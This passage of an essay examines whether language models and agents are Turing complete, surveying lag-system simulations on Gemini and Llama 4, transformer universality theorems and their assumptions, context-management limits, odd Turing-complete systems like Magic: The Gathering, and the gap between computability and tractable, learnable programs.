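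Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model in this test as "unaided". That is fair compared with the 2023 setup, since no code interprets the output or keeps track of a head. But something still has to store the string, show the model two symbols at a time and add its answer to the end. In the scaffold from the first section, `choose_text` returns the list of rules and the next two symbols, and `memory` is the string. The model's output goes to the far end of a string that may be millions of symbols long, rather than directly after the text it has just read, as in an ordinary chatbot. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this "might seem peculiar".

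Dividing the work into separate calls keeps each task the same size. In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to run *tag systems*, close relatives of lag systems, for up to 30 steps in a single answer. At each step the model had to read the first symbol of a string, add the output for that symbol to the end, delete the first two symbols and write out the whole new string. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, even for the strongest models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wu and colleagues concluded that failure was inevitable because language models build each output on the last. The Gemini result with separate calls suggests a narrower conclusion, that an error in a long answer can make everything after it wrong, but a model that handles each step in a new call, given the rules and two symbols to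 look up, can get every case right.

### Llama 4 and the fourteen rules that add memory

A proof that depends on a particular model's outputs is hard to check once the model is gone. The researchers cut the lag system down to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols and repeated the test on a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired that model too. So in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) ran the test again on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

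They also stated precisely what a model has to do to pass. Let *E* be the code that turns symbols of the lag system into tokens, and let *S* be the fixed prompt with the rules. For every rule that turns the pair *s*₁*s*₂ into an output *t*, the model *M* must satisfy

*M*(*S* *E*(*s*₁) *E*(*s*₂)) = *E*(*t*), followed by a signal to stop.

Different symbols must have different codes, so that the string can always be decoded. If all 1,857 equations hold, then the model, applied again and again, simulates U15,2 exactly on any input. With the prompt that Lewandowski and colleagues found, Llama 4 satisfied all of them. (They report that untrained networks can pass a version of the same test.)

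Of the rules, 1,843 output a single symbol. Applying one of these deletes one symbol and adds one, so the string stays the same length. The other 14 rules output two symbols, and without them the system would not be Turing complete.

They are used when the simulated head moves off the right-hand end of the tape used so far. The string has an end marker, written # below. Parentheses mark the head's position, and an underscore is a blank square, as in the add-one example. The string turns as before, but the head now stays with its symbol until a rule moves it.

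```
step   string              adds
0       1   0  (#)         1
1       0  (#)  1          0
2      (#)  1   0          (_) #
3       1   0  (_)  #
```

At step 2 the head is on the end marker, so the rule adds two symbols, a blank square with the head on it and then the end marker. The string now has four symbols instead of three, and the Turing machine has one more square of tape. The number of such rules is consistent with U15,2's table, in which the machine can enter seven states by moving right. The symbol after the end marker can be 0 or 1, which makes fourteen combinations.

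If the string could never grow, the system would eventually halt or repeat itself, like a laptop with fixed memory. Wang used this argument in 1963 to show that a program can always work out whether a lag system will halt if none of the system's rules outputs more than one symbol. No such program exists for a universal machine. The same limit applies to language models, by corollaries in the 2024 paper. A system that outputs one symbol per step can do any computation that fits in the space its input takes up, but it can't simulate every Turing machine.

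Writing two symbols instead of one is a small change for a language model, which already produces a stop signal when it finishes an answer. Here, the system uses that signal to determine whether to add one symbol or two to the end of the string.

### What the proofs assume and what people supplied

Both proofs require the model to give the same output every time it sees the same prompt. The researchers set the decoding rule to pick the most likely token and, in the later tests, also fixed the seeds, the starting values for any random choices in the software. If the hardware can still occasionally change an output, as Millidge warned, a correct answer during the check doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the same prompt later.

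The proofs also allow no mistakes. If the model even once answered `op=A` where U15,2's table has B, the machine would continue in the wrong state. Nothing in the system would catch the error, because a wrong state or symbol looks just like a right one. The researchers therefore had to look for a prompt that made the model follow every rule exactly. For Llama 4, they automated the search with a program that started from a plain-language description of the task and revised the prompt in response to the rules the model had just got wrong.

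The memory, which was the dictionary in 2023 and the string in the later tests, must also be able to grow without limit.

Under these conditions, the tests establish premise 3 for particular models in particular setups. Those models are now old, but the result still holds. The tests show that a language model can execute a program that someone gives it, not that it can choose or write one. If someone translated a program that runs an online shop into U15,2's code and put it in the string, Llama 4's input at each step would contain only the rules and two short codes, with nothing about customers or stock. Anything it had learned about shops in training would make no difference, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rules much faster.

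Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that if a model is a universal computer, some prompt exists for any computable behavior. On this view, when a model fails at a reasoning task, the cause is the prompt rather than a limit on what the model can compute. They call the ease of finding a suitable prompt *programmability*, and they think training improves it by letting people state what they want in ordinary language. Their conclusion holds in principle, given unlimited memory and time. But the prompt might have to spell out the whole method step by step, in which case finding it is as hard as writing the program.

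## The objection that the proofs do not describe deployed models

Before the tests on Gemini and Llama 4, theorists had spent several years proving that transformers can simulate Turing machines. People often shorten these theorems to "transformers are Turing complete", and some take that as a fact about the models they use every day. *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) answers the charge that language models only mimic text by calling the transformer "a fully capable, programmable computer".

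The theorems are narrower than the claim that transformers are Turing-complete. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved one of the best known in 2019 and published a fuller version in 2021. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) first state it as "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1" and label that version "too informal". The next version adds the conditions that the transformer uses an idealized kind of attention, has access to each token's position and can write out intermediate steps.

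Cui and colleagues see a more fundamental problem than missing conditions. They argue that most of these theorems describe an endless series of larger and larger models, while a company deploys one fixed model.

### One model or a family of models

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a model, a decoding rule and a context manager. In their *fixed-system* setting, all three stay the same, and the system must handle inputs of any length. In their *scaling-family* setting, the theorist may choose a new model for each input length, with a longer context window or greater numerical precision.

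They compare the second setting to circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with a set number of input wires. A circuit for adding 8-bit numbers can't add 9-bit ones, so covering every length takes a family of circuits, like the shelf of addition tables described earlier. In 1972 John Savage proved that if a program answers a yes-or-no question in *T*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n*, then for each *n* a circuit with on the order of *T*(*n*)² gates can answer it. His result limits how large the circuits need to be, but it does not show that a circuit is a universal computer.

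Some yes-or-no questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers them correctly for every input. A family of circuits can still answer them. There are only finitely many inputs of any one length, so a finite table can hold all the right answers for that length, and some circuit reproduces that table. Together, these circuits answer the question for every input, but no procedure can determine which circuits to build.

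The main transformer theorems don't have this problem, because each gives a procedure for constructing the model at any length. The procedure is finite, so a program could follow it, building a model for the task and replacing it with a bigger one when needed. But that program would be outside the model.

### What each theorem lets grow

A transformer produces each token using *attention*, which gives every earlier token in its window a weight and averages information about them according to the weights. In a typical proof, the model writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the head's move. The model can only add text, so it never erases a square. To find the symbol on the square under the head, it has to look back for the last token that recorded a write there.

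The context window must therefore hold the entire history, which is *n* + *t* tokens for an input of length *n* and a run of *t* steps. The numbers inside the network may also need more precision as the history grows, since it takes about 20 bits to tell a million positions apart.

The precision required by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's 2024 theorem grows only with the logarithm of the length. Pérez and colleagues assumed exact fractions, with no limit on the number of digits. Three later papers let different things grow: *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025), *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026).

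| Theorem | Context window | Precision of the numbers | Size of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | grows with input and steps | unlimited | fixed |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | grows with input and steps | grows with the logarithm of the length | fixed |
| Li and Wang | grows with the tape used | fixed | fixed |
| Jiang and colleagues | grows exponentially with steps | grows in proportion to steps | fixed |
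| Brösamle and Eckstein | grows with steps, or with the tape used | almost fixed | grows with the logarithm of the steps or tape |

Cui and colleagues tabulate fourteen such works. The window grows in all of them, and only two keep the precision constant.

Li and Wang's proof is one of the two. They treat the window as a queue through which the Turing machine's tape cycles, much like the string of a lag system, so the window needs to be only as long as the stretch of tape in use. For a computation of a million steps on 100 squares of tape, Merrill and Sabharwal's method needs a window of about a million tokens, while Li and Wang's needs about 100. However, Li and Wang's method may require the model to write on the order of 100 million tokens, because a single move can take a full cycle of the tape. Their second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), considerably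 reduced the number of tokens the model must write.

They were thinking partly of agents. An agent that keeps interacting with the world accumulates a history with no maximum length, and if longer histories required bigger models, someone would have to keep replacing the model. In their construction, lengthening the window changes the formula that encodes positions but no other numbers in the network. I find it hard to call the result a different model, although strictly it is one, and Cui and colleagues count the change as scaling.

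Most of these proofs also use *hard attention*, which puts all the weight on the tokens with the highest score. Real models use *softmax*, which gives every token in the window some weight. Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers can be Turing complete if the network encodes how far apart tokens are. Without that encoding, the class of transformers they studied was Turing complete only for restricted kinds of input, such as strings of one repeated letter. The number of tokens the model must write grows exponentially with the number of steps it simulates.

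Brösamle and Eckstein's model is the closest to the networks that companies run. It uses softmax and rounds numbers as real software does, and instead lets the network's depth and width grow slowly. By their calculation, a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. At a billion tokens a second, reaching that length would take about 3 × 10^21 years. The complaint about families therefore loses much of its practical force, because a single member of this family, built for the longest computation anyone could ever run, would never need replacing.

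It also leaves another gap, because the theorem proves that suitable networks exist, not that training finds them. To investigate this, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that kept the context short by regularly replacing their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working failed once it got too long. Larger models did better on long contexts, but doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

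### What one fixed model can do

Cui and colleagues then asked what a system can compute if the model never changes, and found that the answer depends on the context manager. They allowed only very simple managers, which can keep text in a queue, move a few tokens at a time and call the model.

One option is to replace earlier text with a summary, and two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have commands that do this. In Cui and colleagues' version, the system fills the window with input, has the model summarize it, discards the summarized text, and reads on. Anything it retains about the earlier text has to be in the window.

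Suppose such a system has to check whether the second half of a document repeats the first half word for word, using the earlier example's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and window of 1,000 tokens. When it reaches the middle of the document, its window could contain any of roughly 10^5,000 texts, but there are 10^5,005 possible first halves that are 1,001 tokens long. At least two different first halves must therefore leave the same text in the window, and from there on the system can't tell them apart. If both documents continue with a copy of one of these first halves, the system returns the same verdict on both, which is wrong for one of them because only one document repeats itself.

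In general, a summarizing system can do no more than a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. It can't recognize every palindrome. It can't check every sum in binary either, so with long enough numbers it fails at a job that a small Turing machine does easily. A longer window helps a lot, because the number of possible contents grows exponentially with its length, but the limit never goes away. (Brösamle and Eckstein's models also write summaries, and they can simulate Turing machines, but only because a longer tape entitles them to a larger model and a longer window.)

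The manager can also keep the whole text outside the window and treat it like the string of a lag system, with the model adding one token at each step. The text never gets longer than the input, so a document of 10,000 tokens gives the system 10,000 tokens of memory. Cui and colleagues proved that such systems can compute exactly what Turing machines can compute with a tape proportional to the length of the input. That is enough to check a sum or compare the two halves of a document, whatever the length.

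One direction of the proof is easy, since a Turing machine can write the text on its tape and work out the model's next token. For the other direction, they relied on Schuurmans and colleagues' proof that rules that read two symbols and write one are enough, and showed how to build a single-layer transformer that follows any set of such rules. The network is a lookup table in another form, with a slot for every ordered pair of tokens, so 262 symbols would need 68,644 slots. Attention and the layer after it work out which two tokens are in the window and switch on the slot for that pair, and the output layer turns the slot into the token that the rule prescribes.

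Turing completeness requires that the text can grow, as it did in the Llama 4 test, and a small change to the manager allows this. At each step, the manager calls the model twice on the same two tokens, with a marker in front that selects the first or second output token. It then adds both output tokens to the end of the text and deletes only one token from the front. The model still predicts one token at a time. Alternatively, the manager can let the model read and write an external memory, as in Schuurmans's first simulation.

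Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a system's computing power more than the transformer does. This is correct on their measure, but the measure is crude. It leaves out speed, and it rates a network built as a lookup table as more powerful than a summarizing agent with the best model available, even though the agent would be the better choice for a practical job such as running a shop.

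### When the scaffold can run Python

Cui and colleagues had to restrict the manager for the same reason that Schuurmans restricted his surrounding code. If the scaffold can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the model does.

Suppose a device replaces the model and answers every message with the same line, an instruction for the scaffold to run the user's program. The device can't add two numbers, but the system as a whole is Turing complete because the user can supply a program for any computable function.

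Many agents in use can run code, so premise 3 is true of them. This proof takes one sentence instead of 29 prompts or 1,857 rules, and it is enough for someone who only needs premise 3. But it is no evidence that the model is capable, because it would hold even if the model were useless. When a person gives an agent a goal and no program, the model has to write the program, and the Python interpreter will run it whether or not it is any good.

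### Why one transformer fails on long sums

A defender of the slogan could reply that nothing in a transformer's design fixes the length of its context window, so perhaps one unchanged model could, in principle, read text of any length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model still isn't Turing complete if it stores its numbers to a fixed number of digits.

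The value of the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... + 1 depends on how many ones it contains. Qiao and colleagues showed that for any model of this kind there is a number *C* such that, once the sum is long enough, adding another *C* copies of "+ 1" does not change the model's output.

They trace this to two effects of rounding. First, the model tracks distances between tokens with sines and cosines, and once the software rounds the angles to a fixed number of digits, the values repeat after *C* positions. Second, extra tokens get no attention. Attention weights are shares of a total, and the model treats each extra token the same as a great many tokens already in the text. If those tokens have any weight, there are so many of them that the total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The paper's rounding rules then treat the total as infinite, which makes every share zero. If those tokens have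 no weight, neither do the extra ones.

So the model writes the same first token for both sums, and every later token is then the same too. Writing out the reasoning doesn't help, because those tokens also match. The two sums have different values, so at least one of the answers is wrong. The overflow part of the proof depends on those rounding rules, and software that handles large totals differently would need a different argument. Li and Wang's theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because their formula for positions changes as the window grows.

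Qiao and colleagues also studied transformers with unlimited precision. Suppose you change one token in a text of *n* tokens, but not the last one. For a network with *L* layers, the model's scores for the next token change by at most

*K* (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) / *n*

where *K* is a constant that depends on the network. The reason is that softmax spreads its weight. The scores that determine the weights can't exceed some fixed size, so in a long text no single token can get more than a small share, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. The change also spreads to later tokens and reaches the end of the text through them, and each further layer adds a factor of ln *n*. With three layers, and leaving *K* aside, the bound falls from about 0.048 at a thousand tokens to about 0.0002 at a million.

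Qiao and colleagues proved that no single transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length while always favoring the right answer by a fixed margin. Changing one digit in a problem changes the answer, but as the text gets longer, the model's scores for the two versions become nearly identical, so it can't keep the margin on both. They also proved that, without the margin requirement, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic at every length, provided that the model has only a limited number of ways to write out its reasoning. It is still unknown whether unlimited precision would be enough without any of these conditions.

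They suggest that the result matters in practice, because a model reading a very long text will be unsure of its answers and may pick the wrong one. I doubt that the formula supports this for large models, which have dozens of layers. With 80 layers and *K* equal to 1, the bound is above 1 at every length from three tokens to about 10^212, so it rules out hardly anything at lengths anyone will use. Real models may well get worse on long texts, but showing that would require tests.

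Their solution to the problem of unlimited length is an agent, which also did better than a single model in their own tests on long arithmetic expressions. It has a memory that stores a text, a transformer called the decision module, another called the execution module, and four simple tools. It works like this:

1. The decision module reads the memory and outputs a signal to continue or stop.
2. If the signal is to continue, a tool prepares the input for the execution module, which works out the next step.
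3. Another tool writes the result to memory, and the loop returns to the decision module.
4. If the signal is to stop, a tool extracts the answer from memory.

For any Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input on which the machine halts. Each pass through the loop carries out one of the machine's steps, so a run of *t* steps takes at most *t* + 1 calls to the decision module. The size and precision of the transformers depend on the machine's rule table but not on the length of the input. If the machine is universal, a single agent can run every program.

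The tools are the same whichever machine the agent imitates, so the rules of the particular machine have to be in the transformers. This makes the theorem more informative than the remark about Python, where the interpreter does all the computing. One transformer can also perform both roles if a prompt indicates which one to perform. But Qiao and colleagues chose these networks' weights to suit the proof. For trained models, the evidence is still Schuurmans's simulations and the later tests on Gemini and Llama 4.

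### No computer or brain has unlimited memory

People often respond to the claim that language models aren't really Turing complete by saying that nothing else is either. The LessWrong forum post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* mentions in passing that language models "are Turing-complete and can implement any algorithms". A commenter objected that a transformer can't simulate an unlimited tape. The author replied that no physical device has an unlimited tape, and that humans are generally intelligent even though they aren't Turing complete "in some narrow sense" either.

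The commenter said that this missed the point, because even with unlimited resources a transformer would run out of distinct position encodings, while an ordinary program would keep running with its code unchanged. The author answered that a computer with a large enough tape would collapse into a black hole, and so would a large enough brain.

I think each of them was right about a different claim. Running a shop until the end of the year requires a finite amount of memory, so a device without an unlimited tape might do it. The author's reply is good enough for the post, which was about what AI systems might be able to do. But the commenter was talking about the definition, and Qiao and colleagues' proof makes that point precise, since rounding causes the position encodings to repeat.

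*Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, also draws the commenter's distinction between the device and its resources. It quotes an essay from Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog. According to the essay, a Turing complete system needs memory that "cannot be bounded by the systems descriptor", meaning by the program or design itself, though physics may still limit the memory. A laptop meets this requirement because a program that runs out of memory on it will finish on a bigger computer. A machine with a fixed number of states does not, because the limit is part of its design.

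Another user, jbash, rejected this because the usual definition says that a program never runs out of tape, and every real computer can run out. Sometimes the design itself sets the limit. A program for the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, can't use more than 64 kilobytes of memory. Noosphere89 eventually decided that they were using different definitions, which seems right to me. The essay's test can help someone compare a laptop with a language model, but jbash's definition can't, because no physical object meets it.

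It is less clear what the test implies for a language model by itself, because people disagree about what belongs to the design. Akhlaghpour wrote a separate critique of the theorems, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), which Cui and colleagues say inspired their paper. He first argued that any transformer is a machine with a fixed number of states because its window has a maximum length, but he withdrew the argument after learning that the design of a transformer sets no such maximum. He also did not object to theorems in which the precision grows, because he considered increasing the precision no different from moving to a computer with more memory.

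In the October 2024 version, he reviewed sixteen papers and concluded that five wrongly claimed Turing completeness for their models, eight had Turing complete models that differed from real transformers in essential ways, and three did not claim Turing completeness but were easy to misread. Some papers fell into more than one group. Li and Wang's first paper and Jiang and colleagues' softmax proof came out after that version.

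Cui and colleagues treat the context window and the number format as part of the model, because a company fixes both before anyone uses it. I think they are right about deployed models, since a customer can't lengthen a model's context window by buying more disks.

Whether a model and its scaffold together are Turing complete depends on how the scaffold manages context. If the agent only summarizes, a bigger disk makes no difference, because the summary still has to fit in the context window. If the agent can save files and read them back, more storage lets the same model and code continue where they would otherwise have stopped, so the agent is Turing complete in the same sense as a laptop. This is true of most coding agents that summarize long sessions, because they usually work with files as well.

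Turing modeled a person with a limited memory and as much paper as they needed, and an agent with files is similar. A brain without paper is limited in size, just as a language model is, so if a language model alone isn't Turing complete, neither is a person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

Turing completeness is therefore a property of the whole system, and premise 3 holds with a correction. Besides a loop, the system needs memory that lets it store new text without a built-in limit and retrieve it later. This matters most for open-ended goals. Suppose an agent that has run a shop for three years needs to know whether a customer sent exactly the same complaint in the first month. It can search for the complaint if it saved every one to a file, but it may have no way to tell if it has only its own summaries.

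## The objection that Turing completeness is too common to predict ability

An agent that can save files and read them back is Turing complete in the same sense as a laptop. But so are a card game, a slideshow, and a row of ones and zeros updated by one short rule. Turing completeness doesn't lead anyone to expect that a card game could run an online shop, so it may not be a reason to expect more of a language model either.

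Someone can accept all four premises and still object that premise 3 is too easy to satisfy, so it can't be used to predict which systems will turn out useful.

### A Turing machine made of trading cards

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, built a universal Turing machine inside a two-player game of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game in which players fight with creatures and spells. Each creature has a color, a type such as Elf or Demon, and a power and toughness, written as a pair of numbers such as 3/3. It dies if its toughness falls to zero.

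In the construction, each creature represents a square of the tape. Its type represents the symbol on the square, so the machine's 18 symbols require 18 creature types. Its size represents the square's distance from the head. The creature under the head is 2/2, its neighbors on either side are 3/3, the next ones out are 4/4, and so on. Creatures to the left of the head are green and those to the right are white.

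The rule table consists of copies of a card called Rotlung Reanimator. As printed, it creates a Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. But other Magic cards can replace one word with another in a card's text, so a player can edit a Reanimator to create a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. The edited card encodes the Turing machine rule "on reading symbol 1 (Aetherborn), write symbol 18 (Sliver) and move left (white)."

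Here is one step, with a green Elf to the left of the head and a white Demon to the right.

```
spell             left        head              right
(start)           Elf 3/3     Aetherborn 2/2    Demon 3/3
Infest            Elf 3/3     Sliver 2/2        Demon 3/3
Cleansing Beam    Elf 3/3     Sliver 4/4        Demon 5/5
Soul Snuffers     Elf 2/2     Sliver 3/3        Demon 4/4
```

Infest lowers every creature's power and toughness by 2 for one turn. This kills only the Aetherborn under the head, and the edited Reanimator replaces it with a white Sliver. With the help of another card, Cleansing Beam then raises the power and toughness of every white creature by 2, and Soul Snuffers lowers those of every creature by 1. The Elf is now the 2/2, so the head has moved one square to the left.

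The machine needs 36 edited cards, one for each combination of its two states and 18 symbols. While one state is active, an effect called phasing makes the other state's cards count as absent. When the machine halts, one of the cards creates a blue Assassin, which lets the first player win on a later turn. If it never halts, the game is a draw.

Churchill's 2012 version worked only if the players agreed to use every optional effect. In the 2019 version every move is compulsory, so even when neither player has a decision left to make, no program can determine in every case who will win. A player can set up this version with a legal 60-card tournament deck, although Churchill and colleagues warn that the rules against slow play might interfere.

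### Slides, images and Rule 110

In 2017 Tom Wildenhain presented a universal Turing machine made entirely of PowerPoint animations, which reads its program from punch cards. According to Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017), it can run any code, "albeit very slowly". Someone has to keep clicking, but only one click is possible at each step, so the person contributes no thinking.

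Rule 110 is simpler still. It applies to a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all change at the same moment. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbor is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbors are 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, the first five steps are:

```
0  0  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  1  1
0  0  0  1  1  1
0  0  1  1  0  1
0  1  1  1  1  1
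1  1  0  0  0  1
```

On long rows, small patterns travel sideways and change when they collide. Matthew Cook proved that these collisions can run any program, given a carefully arranged starting row.

Rule 110 is also convenient for proving that other systems are Turing complete, because one only has to get the other system to follow it. The online catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists encodings of Rule 110 in SVG, an image format, and in CSS, the language that styles web pages. It also includes `mov`, a processor instruction that only copies data but is enough by itself to run the video game Doom. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds another card game to the list.

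According to the catalogue, Turing completeness is common because designers need to take care to avoid it. A feature that repeatedly finds and replaces text may turn out to implement a tag system, and anything that changes according to its neighbors may turn out to implement a rule like Rule 110. Not every such rule is enough, since one of the 256 rules of the same form as Rule 110 just turns every cell to 0. But a system with room to grow and a slightly flexible way of changing its contents is often already Turing complete.

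### Networks that nobody trained

Language models turn out to be over the line before anyone trains them. At the end of their 2024 paper, Schuurmans and colleagues offered a conjecture that they admitted was extreme: a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. (A network's weights are its internal numbers. They start out random, and training adjusts them.)

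Lewandowski and colleagues tested this with the same 1,857 rules that they used on Llama 4. They gave networks random weights and then froze them, so that nothing the networks did could come from training. A network like this can't follow a prompt. Instead, the researchers looked for a *codebook*, which assigns each of the 249 symbols its own list of numbers. Applying one rule takes four operations:

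1. An encoder looks up the codes for the two symbols at the front of the string.
2. The frozen network turns the two codes into a new list of numbers.
3. The software rounds this list to the nearest code in the codebook.
4. A decoder turns that code back into a symbol, which goes on the end of the string.

The network must also produce a stop signal after the one or two symbols that the rule prescribes.

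The researchers trained the encoder and decoder, which are also small networks, but left the main network unchanged. In each round, they checked all 1,857 rules and adjusted the encoder and decoder to reduce the errors. They allowed up to 20,000 rounds, and some runs succeeded after about 1,000. By the same induction as before, a network that gets every rule right can run any program.

The experiments covered three designs. One used attention, as transformers do. Another was a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and carries a running state. The third adjusted a small internal network as it read each input and then reset it. The search for a codebook failed below a minimum size, which differed between designs. At a width of 64, meaning that each code was a list of 64 numbers, the search succeeded for every design from all 30 random starting points.

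### Whether the encoder does the work

The random network could have done some of the computing, even though other parts were trained. Suppose a frozen device can only add two numbers, and the rule to carry out is "a followed by b gives c". If the codes are a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the device follows the rule, because 1 + 2 = 3. Whoever chose the codes had to know the rule, but the device did the combining.

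The experiment works the same way. The encoder handles one symbol at a time, so it can't apply a rule that depends on two. The decoder only translates a code back into its symbol. Only the frozen network combines the two symbols, so the strong version of the suspicion is wrong.

A weaker version of the objection is right. Random weights contain no information about U15,2, so everything specific to its rules must have come in through the codebook. The codebook had plenty of room for the rules, which amount to at most about 15,000 bits. With 249 symbols and a stop signal, a codebook of width 64 has 250 × 64 = 16,000 adjustable numbers.

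The adding device also shows why the frozen part matters. Addition ignores order, so no choice of codes would let the device follow a second rule, "b followed by a gives a", as well as the first. A network has to be rich enough to distinguish such cases. The minimum sizes may not measure how rich, because one setting controlled both network size and code length. A small network may have failed only because its codebook was too small.

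The universal computer in this experiment is therefore an untrained network together with a trained codebook. The codebook is no reason to dismiss the result, since every universal machine needs some encoding, and this one is finite and fixed before the run begins. The setup closely resembles the card game, where the edited cards hold the rule table and the ordinary rules of Magic carry it out.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a model already has its computational power before training, and that training adds programmability, since an untrained model responds usefully only to a specially constructed code. The researchers also count techniques such as fine-tuning and prompts that ask a model to think step by step as improvements in programmability.

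The researchers' tests show programmability improving. In 2023, Schuurmans needed a separate prompt for each state and expected better models to be less brittle. A year later, a single prompt was enough for all of Gemini's rules.

The conclusion is sound, but accepting it means accepting most of the objection. If random networks have the same computational power as the best models, everything people pay for in a model is a matter of programmability, and Turing completeness doesn't predict how programmable a model is.

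### Finding the program

To get from "some program runs a shop" to "we can have a program that runs a shop", somebody has to find the program. There is a method that always works when a solution exists and a computer can check it. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a *universal search*, which runs every possible program and gives the shorter ones more time. It works in phases. In phase *k*, it runs each program of length *l*, up to *k* bits, for

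2^(*k* − *l*) steps

and checks whatever comes out. If some program of *l* bits produces a solution, and running and checking it takes *t* steps, the search succeeds within about

4 × 2^*l* × *t* steps.

(This assumes a way of writing programs in which no program is the beginning of another, so that phase *k* takes at most 2^*k* steps in total.)

For a fixed program, 2^*l* is a constant, so in theory the search is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor. In practice, that constant makes the search far too slow. There are 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits. A computer that tried 10^18 of them every second would take about 40,000 years to try them all, and about 41 million years if the programs were ten bits longer. 100 bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, enough for `print(2 + 2)`.

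Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, applied the same idea to agents in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run. It considers only policies whose programs are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each policy must also estimate how much reward it will earn, and AIXItl uses only policies that it has proved never overestimate. On every turn, it runs all of these policies and follows the one with the highest estimate.

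By Hutter's measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any policy it could admit. He therefore settled more than twenty years ago whether a program for a general autonomous agent exists. But each action takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. With 100-bit policies (*l* = 100) and one step for each (*t* = 1), a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would take 40,000 years to choose its first action, not counting the proof search.

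### Running the program

Even a program that someone has already found may take too long to run. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the useful question is which of them a computer can solve in a reasonable time. This question matters beyond engineering because the differences in running time are often like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

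Computer scientists usually call a method efficient, and a problem *tractable*, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*². They call a method inefficient if the number of steps grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. If *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2^*n* is about 10^30, the number of steps in the 40,000-year search.

One of Aaronson's examples comes from a letter that Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1956. Turing and Church had shown that no program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel asked whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. That question is computable, because a program can check every string up to that length, but for *n* = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Gödel saw that a much faster method might exist, and that a machine that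 could answer in a number of steps proportional to *n* or *n*² could replace the mental effort of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions. Whether such a method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

An agent faces similar exponential growth when it plans. If it has ten possible actions at each step and looks 30 steps ahead, there are 10^30 plans. Comparing all of them is computable but would take too long to be useful, so Gao's design samples some of them instead. Premise 1 requires only a good enough policy, and finding one may take little compute even when finding the best one would take too much.

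The line between efficient and inefficient methods isn't always a reliable guide, as Aaronson accepts. A method that takes *n*^10,000 steps counts as efficient. The simulations behind premise 3 have a milder form of this problem. U15,2 can take about *t*^6 steps to simulate *t* steps, which also counts as efficient. But if a shop's program needs a million steps to process an order, U15,2 could need 10^36 steps, which would take about 32 billion years at 10^18 steps a second.

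### Learning the program

Engineers produce a language model's behavior by training the model on examples, not by writing the behavior by hand or trying every program. A skeptic can therefore accept that a suitable program exists and would run fast enough, but still doubt that a model could learn it from any realistic amount of data.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit proposed. All the proposed limits concern human-level use of language.

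| Type | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Computability | No Turing machine can do it |
| 2. Complexity | A Turing machine can do it, but only in an unrealistic amount of time |
| 3. Learnability | A fast program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data |
| 4. Representation | A language model can't contain the mechanism that the task requires |
| 5. Category error | Using language isn't computation at all |

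Guerzhoy divides each of the first two types into a definite version and a "may be" version, because a definite claim needs a proof. He puts Penrose's Gödel argument in type 1 and the comparison of language models to parrots in type 4.

His main finding is that surprisingly many arguments belong to type 3, even when they sound stronger. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that human-level language requires a *world model*, an internal picture of how things work, and that language models don't have one. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is whether training on text would produce a world model.

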